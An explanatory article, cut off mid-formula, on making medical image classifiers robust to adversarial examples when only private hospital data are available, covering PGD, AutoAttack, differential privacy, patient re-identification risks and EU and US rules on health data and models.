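# Adversarial robustness of models trained on sensitive data with no public data from the same field

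## What does robustness without public data from the same field mean?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Suppose a hospital wants this property in a classifier that labels children's chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "normal". The hospital has a few thousand labelled images, all of its own patients, and is not allowed to publish them. Real medical datasets can be this small. *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon* (2020) presents a collection of small medical-image datasets, one of which has 5,856 children's chest X-rays, 4,708 of them for training. According to *Taylor-Series Expanded Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), these X-rays come from the routine care of children aged one to five at one medical centre in Guangzhou. Another dataset in the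 collection has only 780 breast ultrasounds.

The best-established way to make an image classifier robust is adversarial training, which means training the model on images that an attack has just altered. It works best with far more data than such a hospital has. People who study everyday photographs can get more training images from the web, but scans are scarcer, and for some kinds there may be no public data at all. The hospital then has only its own images and models that other people trained on other kinds of data. Researchers study how much robustness the hospital can get from either, and how much accuracy and patient privacy it loses.

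### How a small change fools a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph, and GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, put the picture in a different class. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker tampers only with the finished model's inputs and not with its training. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. Researchers who test a defence usually assume a white-box attacker because they want to know the worst case.

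The perturbation budget puts a number on "slightly". It is the largest change an attacker may make, and what it allows depends on how one measures change. Suppose the brightness of each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to four of the 256 grey levels in an 8-bit image. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, which is the ordinary straight-line distance in a space with one axis per pixel. An ℓ2 budget of 3 would let an attacker turn nine pixels of a greyscale image from black to white if the rest stayed the same, which an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 forbids. But shifting every pixel of a 224×224 greyscale image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget.

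*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) gives 4/255 and 8/255 as the common ℓ∞ budgets. Medical studies have largely adopted these values from work on photographs, and no property of X-rays makes them a natural choice.

Researchers on robustness and researchers on privacy both write ε for their budget. To keep the two apart, let $r$ be the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a classifier that computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and answers with the highest-scoring class. If the classifier correctly puts image $x$ in class $c$, then $x'$ is an adversarial example when

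$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(x') \neq c, \qquad d(x, x') \le r, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n .$$

Here $d$ is the chosen distance and $n$ is the number of pixels. The last condition just ensures that $x'$ is still a valid image.

It is not obvious why four grey levels should be enough to change an answer. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with a linear model, and the arithmetic is short. Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds everything up and answers "pneumonia" if the total score is above zero. A 224×224 greyscale image has 50,176 pixels. Say the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, so that no pixel matters much by itself. The attacker looks at the sign of each weight and pushes that pixel up or down by 4/255, whichever lowers the score. Every push works in the same direction, so the total shift is

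$$\frac{4}{255} \times 0.01 \times 50{,}176 \approx 7.9 .$$

If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, the attack lowers its confidence in pneumonia from 98% (a score of 4) to 2% (a score of about −3.9), although no pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, it would typically move the score by about 0.035. The attack works because its many tiny changes all line up with the weights, and its effect grows with the number of pixels.

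Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough to share linear models' weakness to adversarial examples. In their tests on handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on images with random noise barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

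### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the min-max objective

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within the perturbation budget. The two can differ greatly. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five MedMNIST datasets and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On images of colon tissue, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 88.55% (averaged over the classes so that common ones do not dominate). Ordinary networks had almost zero robust accuracy on every dataset. Adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies between 57% and 74%, but clean accuracy on the colon images fell to 76.08%.

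Adversarial training has a compact mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, where the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker move first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le r} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

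In the formula, the inner maximisation takes an image $x$ with true label $y$ and finds the altered image, within the budget, on which the current model does worst. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters so that the loss is small even on that image. If the loss is small for every permitted $x'$, no permitted attack can succeed. The formula averages over $P$, the whole population of images the model might be given. The hospital can average only over its few thousand images, and robust training needs more examples than ordinary training to make up for that.

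Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). With a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or better, from a random point within the budget around it. A pixel at grey level 120 might start at 122.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It tells, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening makes the model's answer worse.
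3. Move every pixel one step in the harmful direction. The example pixel goes from 122 to 123.
4. Project back: any pixel that has strayed more than four levels from its original value returns to the edge of the allowed range. The example pixel can climb to 124 and no further.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times (Mouton and colleagues used ten steps in training and 100 when they wanted a stronger attack).

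In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, and $\Pi$ is the projection in step 4. The training algorithm then updates the model on the altered image with its correct label, takes the next batch of images, and attacks again from scratch, because the model has changed in the meantime. With ten attack steps, every ordinary training step drags ten extra passes through the network behind it, which is why the method is slow.

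PGD finds an image that raises the model's loss, but not necessarily the one that raises it most. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The attacks ended at different points, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. From this they conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

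### What AutoAttack adds

The conjecture has held up reasonably well for adversarially trained models but is a poor guide for other defences. Croce and Hein found two weak points in PGD as people commonly use it: the fixed step size, which can leave the attack well short of the maximum loss, and the cross-entropy loss function. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. The model then looks robust only because the attack has stalled. Croce and Hein showed that dividing all the class scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's answers, could be enough to make the attack work again.

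Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without any settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress slows and continues from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a loss function that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and tries out random changes, keeping those that help.

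An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks helps because they tend to fail on different models. One classifier of small photographs appeared to keep 79.67% accuracy under the first attack, but it kept 40.22% under all four together.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. One defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero, while the adversarially trained photograph classifier of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

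Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might lower it further. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and NIST also recommends attacks designed against the specific defence. Results from studies that report only a few steps of PGD, including much of the medical literature, deserve more scepticism.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and source data

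People with a few thousand images rarely train a network from scratch. They usually adapt one that has already been trained on a large collection. The earlier training is called pretraining, and the collection is the source data, typically ImageNet (labelled photographs of everyday things in a thousand classes) or images from the web. Ngnawé and colleagues describe the adapted model as a pretrained backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers that summarise it, and a new, randomly initialised head, which turns those numbers into classes such as "pneumonia" and "normal". Fine-tuning trains this combination further on the new task. Using a model on a new task without training it on that task's data is called zero-shot use.

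Adversarial training can happen at either stage. It is called robust pretraining when done on the source data and robust fine-tuning when done on the new task. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that nearly all widely used models in public repositories had ordinary pretraining, so a hospital that downloads one should expect to do robust fine-tuning without robust pretraining.

### What privacy means for a trained model

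The hospital may keep its scans private and still expose information about them by releasing the model. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. If the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, for example, a successful attack reveals that the person has the disease. In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct recognisable training data from the model, although NIST notes that against classifiers this produces images typical of a class, not exact copies of the training images.

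A failed attack of this kind proves little, because a stronger one may exist. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, gives this as the reason why privacy researchers prefer a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does. Differential privacy is that guarantee. It limits how much one person's record can change the outcome of training. Let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves chance, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. Then $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

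$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Differential privacy guarantees that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if any one record had been missing. "Almost" means within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small extra allowance δ. The privacy budget ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stronger. Suppose some outcome has a probability of 0.03% without a certain patient's scan. At ε = 1, including the scan can raise this to about 0.08%. At ε = 8, it can raise it to about 89%, so the formal guarantee protects the patient very little. DP-SGD, the standard training algorithm, gets its guarantee by clipping each record's gradient and adding noise.

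The definition of a record matters in hospital data because one patient can contribute several images. The US National Institutes of Health's ChestX-ray14 dataset has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. A guarantee for single images gives weaker protection to a patient who contributed ten. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this record-level guarantee from user-level differential privacy, in which $D$ and $D'$ differ by everything that one person contributed. The user-level guarantee matches what a patient would take "private" to mean, but it reduces accuracy more.

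### Three degrees of scarcity

"No public data" can describe quite different situations, which are often confused. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), a study of sensitive tables such as birth records, counts a dataset as public if computing on it uses up none of the private dataset's privacy budget. A hospital can then train on it as often as it likes. The definition does not depend on whether the people in the dataset mind its use. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object in *Position* that web images and texts may also be sensitive, and that differential privacy in fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data.

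With no useful public data, the hospital starts from random parameters and has only its own scans. For images, this is mostly an experimental choice, because anyone can download a network pretrained on photographs. Mouton and colleagues used no pretrained weights so that whatever their networks learned came from the medical images.

**Public data may exist only in other fields.** This is the central case for a hospital, which can find plenty of public photographs but no public scans of the right kind. The difficulty depends on how much the scans differ from the photographs. Tramèr and colleagues contrast two results from models of the early 2020s. CLIP, trained on images and captions from the web, correctly classified 96.2% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 set without training on them. BASIC-L, a larger model of the same type, reached only 59.6% on PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of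 lymph-node tissue images where guessing gives 50%. CLIP's training data included many examples of the things shown in CIFAR-10, whereas tissue samples are rare on the web.

In-domain public data means freely usable data of the same kind as the private data, such as the same type of scan of comparable patients. Even a small amount is useful beyond pretraining. Using private records to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, can leak information, so a common recommendation is to choose them on public data that resemble the private data. A hospital without such data cannot do this. The boundary of a field is also not sharp. The hospital with the children's X-rays could use NIH ChestX-ray14, which shows the same part of the body, but its patients are mostly adults and its labels cover fourteen findings.

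Tramèr and colleagues call the two ends of this range "Transfermania" and "Privacyland". In Transfermania, public data represent every sensitive task well and a pretrained model needs only light adaptation. In Privacyland, the sensitive tasks have little in common with anything public. They thought nobody yet knew which one describes medicine. A later version of their essay cited evidence for Transfermania: models pretrained on large sets of photographs and then privately fine-tuned came close to the best non-private results on two large chest X-ray datasets. They added that the study did not include a comparison with training from scratch, so it was hard to say how much the pretraining had contributed. The study also concerned accuracy on unaltered images, and robustness under attack could turn out differently.

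### Public datasets as stand-ins for private ones

Researchers almost never run these experiments on truly private data, because other people could not check the results. Instead, they treat a public medical dataset as private, often one from the MedMNIST collection. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) provides 708,069 two-dimensional and 9,998 three-dimensional images in 18 ready-made datasets. Researchers also often use PatchCamelyon and CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, in this way. Chen and colleagues treated NIH ChestX-ray14 as the sensitive data and used CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, another large chest X-ray set, as public data from the same field, although other studies treat CheXpert as private.

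This practice is sensible, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend using sensitive datasets that their owners have released for research rather than everyday photographs like CIFAR-10. But it means that researchers rarely test the strict case directly, since a type of scan for which no similar data are public has no public benchmark. Instead, they simulate this case by picking a field that has public data and agreeing not to use them. This rule is also hard to enforce when they start from a model pretrained on web data, because the "private" images may have been online when those data were collected. Tramèr and colleagues describe this problem for photographs: parts of ImageNet turned up in a much larger private collection, and researchers had to remove the near-duplicates before using it for pretraining.

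The images also differ in size. MedMNIST images were originally 28×28 pixels, and many experiments still use small images, although *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) lists versions up to 224×224. Mouton and colleagues used 32×32 images, which give the attacker 1,024 pixels to change instead of the 50,176 in the linear example. They expect similar trends at higher resolution but have not tested them.

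## Which privacy rules restrict the data, and what do they allow?

A hospital that cannot share its scans "for privacy reasons" may face any of three constraints. Confinement means the scans may not leave the site, or the computer system where people are permitted to work on them. A disclosure constraint means the hospital may release the trained model only if nobody can use it to learn about individual patients. Deletion means the scans will be deleted some time after training, so nobody can use them to improve the model later.

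When data is confined to a hospital, the usual solution is to run the computation there. An outside researcher can send code to the hospital, or several hospitals can use federated learning, in which they exchange model updates and keep their scans. Confinement does not stop a hospital from downloading public material, such as a network pretrained on photographs. To limit disclosure, the hospital can train with differential privacy, attack its own model to see what leaks, or restrict who may use it. If the scans must be deleted, it can make the model robust while they still exist, or look for methods that add robustness later without them.

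People often use a technique designed for one privacy constraint to meet a different one. Federated learning keeps every scan at its hospital, but the finished model may still reveal who was in the data. DP-SGD limits what the model reveals, but it needs access to the original scans. Deleting the scans does not remove what the model has already retained.

### De-identification under HIPAA

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. Once a hospital has de-identified the information, the rule no longer restricts it. The US Department of Health and Human Services explains the two permitted ways to do this in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012).

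Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier and must not actually know that the remaining data could identify the patient. The list includes names, medical record numbers, device serial numbers, full-face photographs "and any comparable images", and all dates related to the patient, except the year. A child's chest X-ray could keep the label "aged 3, 2026" but not the day of the scan.

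Under HIPAA's Expert Determination method, someone with statistical expertise judges whether the intended recipient could identify a patient, and documents the analysis. The expert must find "that the risk is very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information, according to the rule as quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *OCR Publishes Guidance for De-Identifying PHI*. HHS sets no number for "very small". Its guidance covers records and gives no test for a trained model.

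### Why removing names is not enough for images

Some identifying information in a scan is easy to find. Scanners write the patient's name and the date into the file header, and some also print them on the image. *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies* (Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual remedies: cleaning the header, blacking out pixels, and, for head scans, removing the face or skull.

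A head MRI records the face as well as the brain, so a scan can identify someone even without a name attached. *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 84 volunteers who had had a head MRI. The researchers photographed the volunteers, reconstructed a face from each scan, and used face-recognition software to match the photographs to the reconstructions. The software ranked the right scan first for 70 people (83%) and among the top five for 80 (95%). A random guess would be right about once in 84 tries. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers knew that everyone they had photographed was among the 84 scans. An archive of many thousands of scans would produce more false matches.

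Removing the face from a scan only partly prevents re-identification. In a 2021 follow-up with 157 volunteers, *Changing the Face of Neuroimaging Research*, Schwarz and colleagues matched 97% of the unaltered scans and still matched between 28% and 38% after running popular face-removal programs.

A chest X-ray can identify a patient even when no name is attached. *Deep Learning-Based Patient Re-Identification Is Able to Exploit the Biometric Nature of Medical Chest X-Ray Data* (Packhäuser, Gündel et al., 2022) describes a network, trained on NIH ChestX-ray14, that decides whether two X-rays show the same person with 95.55% accuracy. Someone who has one named X-ray of a patient could use such a network to find that patient's images in a de-identified public collection and read the attached diagnoses. The need for a named X-ray limits who could do this, but a hospital could remove every identifier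 on the Safe Harbor list and still publish images that can be linked to a patient. That is a good reason for caution and helps explain why in-domain public data are scarce.

### Health data and trained models under the GDPR

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, or scientific research that EU or national law permits with safeguards. A hospital also needs one of the general legal bases in Article 6. Because national laws on research differ, whether a hospital can train on scans without asking each patient may depend on its member state.

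Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace the names and somebody keeps the key, remain personal data, while anonymous data are exempt. Whether data are anonymous depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, including their cost and the available technology. Unlike Safe Harbor, this test has no fixed list of identifiers to remove, and data that pass it today may fail when face recognition improves. The GDPR also contributes to the deletion constraint, because nobody may keep identifiable data longer than the purpose requires, although the rules for research are looser.

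In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous, even though it consists only of parameters. Information about people in the training data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if, given the means somebody might reasonably use, it is very unlikely that they would extract personal data about the training subjects from the model itself or obtain such data from its answers, whether on purpose or by accident.

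The likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. A membership inference attack that does barely better than chance on average over 4,708 X-rays may still succeed against the one child whose rare malformation looks like nothing else in the data. Differential privacy suits the condition better because its guarantee covers every record, including the unusual ones.

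National authorities decide case by case, and the EDPB gives them a list of evidence to consider, none of it conclusive by itself. The list includes:

- whether the developer used techniques such as differential privacy;
- how the model held up against membership inference, model inversion and similar attacks;
- how the amount of training data compares with the number of parameters.

ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, has about 11 million parameters. If a hospital trains it on 4,708 X-rays, the network has more than 2,000 parameters per image, which gives it ample capacity to memorise the images. If a model passes an attack test, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts this only as evidence that the model resists the attacks tested. The EDPB mentions differential privacy but doesn't set a privacy budget, so a hospital cannot know in advance whether ε = 8 will be enough.

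Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, but it does apply to each new patient's scan that a doctor feeds into it. If the model is not anonymous, publishing it means publishing personal data, in this case health data. The EDPB's analysis did not cover Article 9, so the hospital itself has to find an exception under that article.

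The EDPB is revising the general test for anonymity. Its 2024 opinion builds on one from 2014, whose test is whether somebody could single out a person in the data, link records about a person, or infer something about them. The EDPB's July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), would replace the 2014 opinion. As the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset could then be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. That might help a hospital that gives a model to a single partner under contract, but it does much less for a hospital that publishes one, since the recipients could include people who hold other records of the same patients. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, and SKW Schwarz (2026), another law firm, noted that EU lawmakers were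 separately discussing GDPR changes that concern the concept of personal data.

### May trained weights leave a secure environment?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, through which researchers and companies will be able to apply for health data that hospitals hold. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its key parts apply only from March 2029. Its rules for applicants impose all three constraints.

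An applicant describes the purpose, the data and the computing resources to a national health data access body. Anyone planning adversarial training must include its extra computation in the request. If anonymised data are enough for the purpose, the access body provides only those. If they aren't, the applicant must explain why and gets pseudonymised data, while the access body or a trusted third party keeps the key.

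Applicants can work on the data only inside a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that admits named people and logs what they do. They may bring in datasets they already hold if they describe them in the application, so they could include public photographs. They may download only non-personal data, and only after the access body has reviewed it. A data permit lasts at most ten years, with one possible extension of up to ten more, and the data in the environment must be deleted within six months after the permit expires. The access body may keep the formula for rebuilding the dataset. But patients can opt out at any time, and a later permit would normally exclude those who had, so the rebuilt dataset could be smaller than the original.

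The provisions on downloads do not mention trained models. Weights can be downloaded if they count as non-personal data, so the EDPB's question about anonymity applies here too. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) point out in *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* that the regulation prescribes no method for checking this. They consider the check straightforward for large aggregated tables and "outright impossible" for some complex mixtures of data.

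Brinkmann and colleagues are more specific about models. They make data users responsible for reducing the risk of leaks, and access bodies ultimately responsible for ensuring that exported models leak no personal information. When a model is too large to assess directly, they want the user to train it on anonymised data or apply a method such as differential privacy. They do not require differential privacy for a model that stays inside the environment and produces only aggregated results. They also advise users to compare the private model with an ordinary one before export, which is sensible because the data for the comparison would not be available outside the environment.

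Both documents come from TEHDAS2, a European project preparing the new system, and neither is legally binding. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to adopt binding requirements for secure processing environments.

Finland and Britain already have such environments. In Finland, users of a system run by CSC, the national computing centre for science, must report every export of results to Findata, the authority that issues data permits. In Britain, the staff of a research environment run a white-box attack on each model before releasing it, using full access to its parameters to look for leakage rather than wrong answers, as HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* explains. Few places have staff who can do this. According to *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, checking models for disclosure is "very much a specialist activity", and many issues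 remain unresolved.

### Rules that demand robustness

Other laws give the hospital, or a company that turns its model into a product, a reason to use adversarial training. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists the attacks that developers must address "where appropriate", including poisoned training data, adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause mistakes) and confidentiality attacks (which extract information from the model). Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale.

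Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a developer whose classifier has 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 cannot tell from the text whether that is appropriate. Technical standards should fill this gap, but they are not ready, and the EU has postponed the obligations. According to the National Law Review (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). As of December 2026, Article 15 therefore does not yet bind the maker of an X-ray classifier, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation does. That regulation requires state-of-the-art software development, including information security, but does not mention adversarial examples.

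Since 2023, section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities and reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* explains what evidence to submit. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) lists evasion as a threat, along with data poisoning and model inversion. FDA guidance contains recommendations, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way. Neither document sets a required robust accuracy, so a manufacturer has to choose a perturbation budget and defend the choice.

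### A hospital that wants to publish a robust model

Suppose a hospital in the EU has a few thousand X-rays of its child patients and wants to publish the weights of a pneumonia classifier that withstands pixel changes of up to 4/255. It has a legal basis for the training itself.

A rule that the data must stay on site causes the hospital little trouble. Its engineers download a network pretrained on photographs and do the robust fine-tuning on the hospital's own computers. The altered X-rays that adversarial training produces have to stay there too, because they would identify a child just as well as the originals. The hospital therefore cannot simply release them as a test set for other researchers. If a second hospital wanted to contribute scans, the two could train the model together without pooling their data.

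Disclosure is harder to deal with because anyone can study published weights for as long as they like, and the hospital cannot take them back. The hospital could use DP-SGD with a guarantee for each patient and accept the loss of accuracy. Or it could train without differential privacy, attack the model and document that the attacks failed. This is weaker evidence, especially as adversarial training may increase leakage. If neither approach convinces the data protection authority, the hospital should treat the model as personal data and keep it in-house, or find a legal basis for giving it to named partners under contract. An online service that only answers queries would hide the weights, but its answers can also leak information about patients.

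People who download the model get the weights but not the scans, so from the first day they are in the same position as if the scans had been deleted. If a clinic elsewhere found that a stronger attack defeats the model, it could not repeat the adversarial training on the original X-rays. The hospital probably could for some years, because it has to keep X-rays as medical records, but it would need a legal basis for the new training. A research group that had trained the model under a European Health Data Space permit would lose the data within six months of the permit's expiry and would have to apply again to retrain it. Such a group should choose its perturbation budget before the first training run and test the model with AutoAttack while it still has the scans.

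## How easily are models trained on medical images fooled?

To choose a perturbation budget, a manufacturer needs some idea of who would attack its model and what that person could change. Discussion of this in medicine goes back largely to Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues' *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019). They looked for attackers inside the health system, where many parties stand to gain or lose money depending on a diagnosis.

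### Who would attack a medical classifier

American doctors and hospitals bill insurers with codes for diagnoses and procedures, and some pick whichever code pays most ("upcoding"). Insurers try to prevent this by using software and demanding proof. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying. A dermatologist who profits from unnecessary operations could then add noise to pictures of borderline moles until the insurer's model classifies them as melanoma. A drug company could alter the chest scans in a trial so that tumours seem to shrink. An insurer could alter retinal photographs of mildly ill patients so that fewer of them qualify for surgery.

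A fraudster could also send in another patient's scan. An insurer could check for this by comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones, because medical images can identify the patient they came from. An adversarial example passes that check because it is still an image of the right patient. In a borderline case, even a specialist may be unable to tell that the model's answer is wrong.

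These attacks were hypothetical. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of the *Science* authors worked, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". According to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*, the *Science* team knew of no cutting-edge attack in healthcare. The nearest real behaviour was upcoding, which Finlayson defended as a fair example in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), but upcoding manipulates billing codes and doesn't require gradients.

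Slee (2019) raised a different objection in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*. Doctors already adjust what they type into rigid systems to get a sensible result for a patient. Altering an image so that a mistaken model gives the right answer is technically the same as an attack, and when the true diagnosis is uncertain, nobody can tell the two apart. Finlayson and Chung's team had suggested that scanners store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each image to expose later changes. Slee replied that this would also block honest workarounds, and that it treats doctors as the main suspects although insurers have motives too. Adversarial training has the same side effect on workarounds, since a model that resists small changes also resists well-meant ones.

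Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, say that developers should worry about attacks if the system's users may have a motive to manipulate its output and can alter the input without anyone noticing. A pneumonia classifier meets these conditions if an insurer pays according to its answers, but hardly does if it only advises the treating radiologist.

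### How far accuracy falls

Finlayson and Chung's team fine-tuned three copies of ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and one melanoma in close-up pictures of moles. Their accuracy on unmodified images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, respectively. A white-box attack with 20 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 reduced all three accuracies to zero.

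Adversarial patches are visible but work on any image. In the white-box setting, they reduced accuracy to less than 1%. Someone could stick such a patch on a camera lens, and the device would then compute its hash from an already altered image, so the hash would not reveal the change.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment on cancer images as evidence that medical models are especially fragile. The researchers fine-tuned VGG16, a pretrained network, to tell malignant from harmless findings in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. They kept a third of each set for testing. Clean accuracy was 75.4% for CT, 76.4% for mammograms and 93.6% for MRI. Under PGD with a budget of 0.004, which is about one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4%,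 well below the 50% or so expected from random guessing. At the same budget, the accuracy of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, fell only from 86.1% to 71.9%.

Adversarial training, in which PGD altered half of each batch, raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 42.9 percentage points for CT, 35.7 for mammograms and 73.2 for MRI. The gains shrank as the attacks became stronger. The researchers used PGD and two simpler gradient attacks but not AutoAttack, so these results may overstate the gains.

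When the researchers removed the 20% of test images whose answers were easiest to flip, the ordinary models' accuracy on the remaining images rose by 5.9 points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI. So the models get easily flipped images wrong more often even without an attack, and a hospital could send those images to a radiologist.

### What the private data alone can give

All these networks were first trained on photographs. Mouton and colleagues started from random parameters instead, so their results show most clearly what a hospital can achieve with only its own images. They investigated why ordinary medical networks are so easily fooled, and suspected "nonrobust features", which are patterns that help predict the diagnosis but that look like noise to a person and that a tiny change can reverse.

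To isolate these patterns they borrowed a trick from earlier work on photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network on the medical dataset.
2. Take each training image that the network classifies correctly and pick a class at random. Run 100 steps of PGD, within 4/255, until the network puts the image in that class.
3. Relabel the image with the random class. An X-ray of healthy lungs may now carry the label "pneumonia", and a radiologist would call it a labelling error.
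4. Train a new network on these images only, then test it on the original test images with their true labels.

In the new training set, the labels match only the fragile patterns planted by the attack and are unrelated to what a person can see. If the new network beats guessing on real images, those patterns must carry real diagnostic information, and it did so on all five datasets. Its accuracy was 59.24% on colon tissue (PathMNIST), where guessing among nine classes gives 11%, and 81.62% on the children's chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

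For the opposite case, networks that rely mainly on stable features, Mouton and colleagues used a form of adversarial training called TRADES. Its loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big),$$

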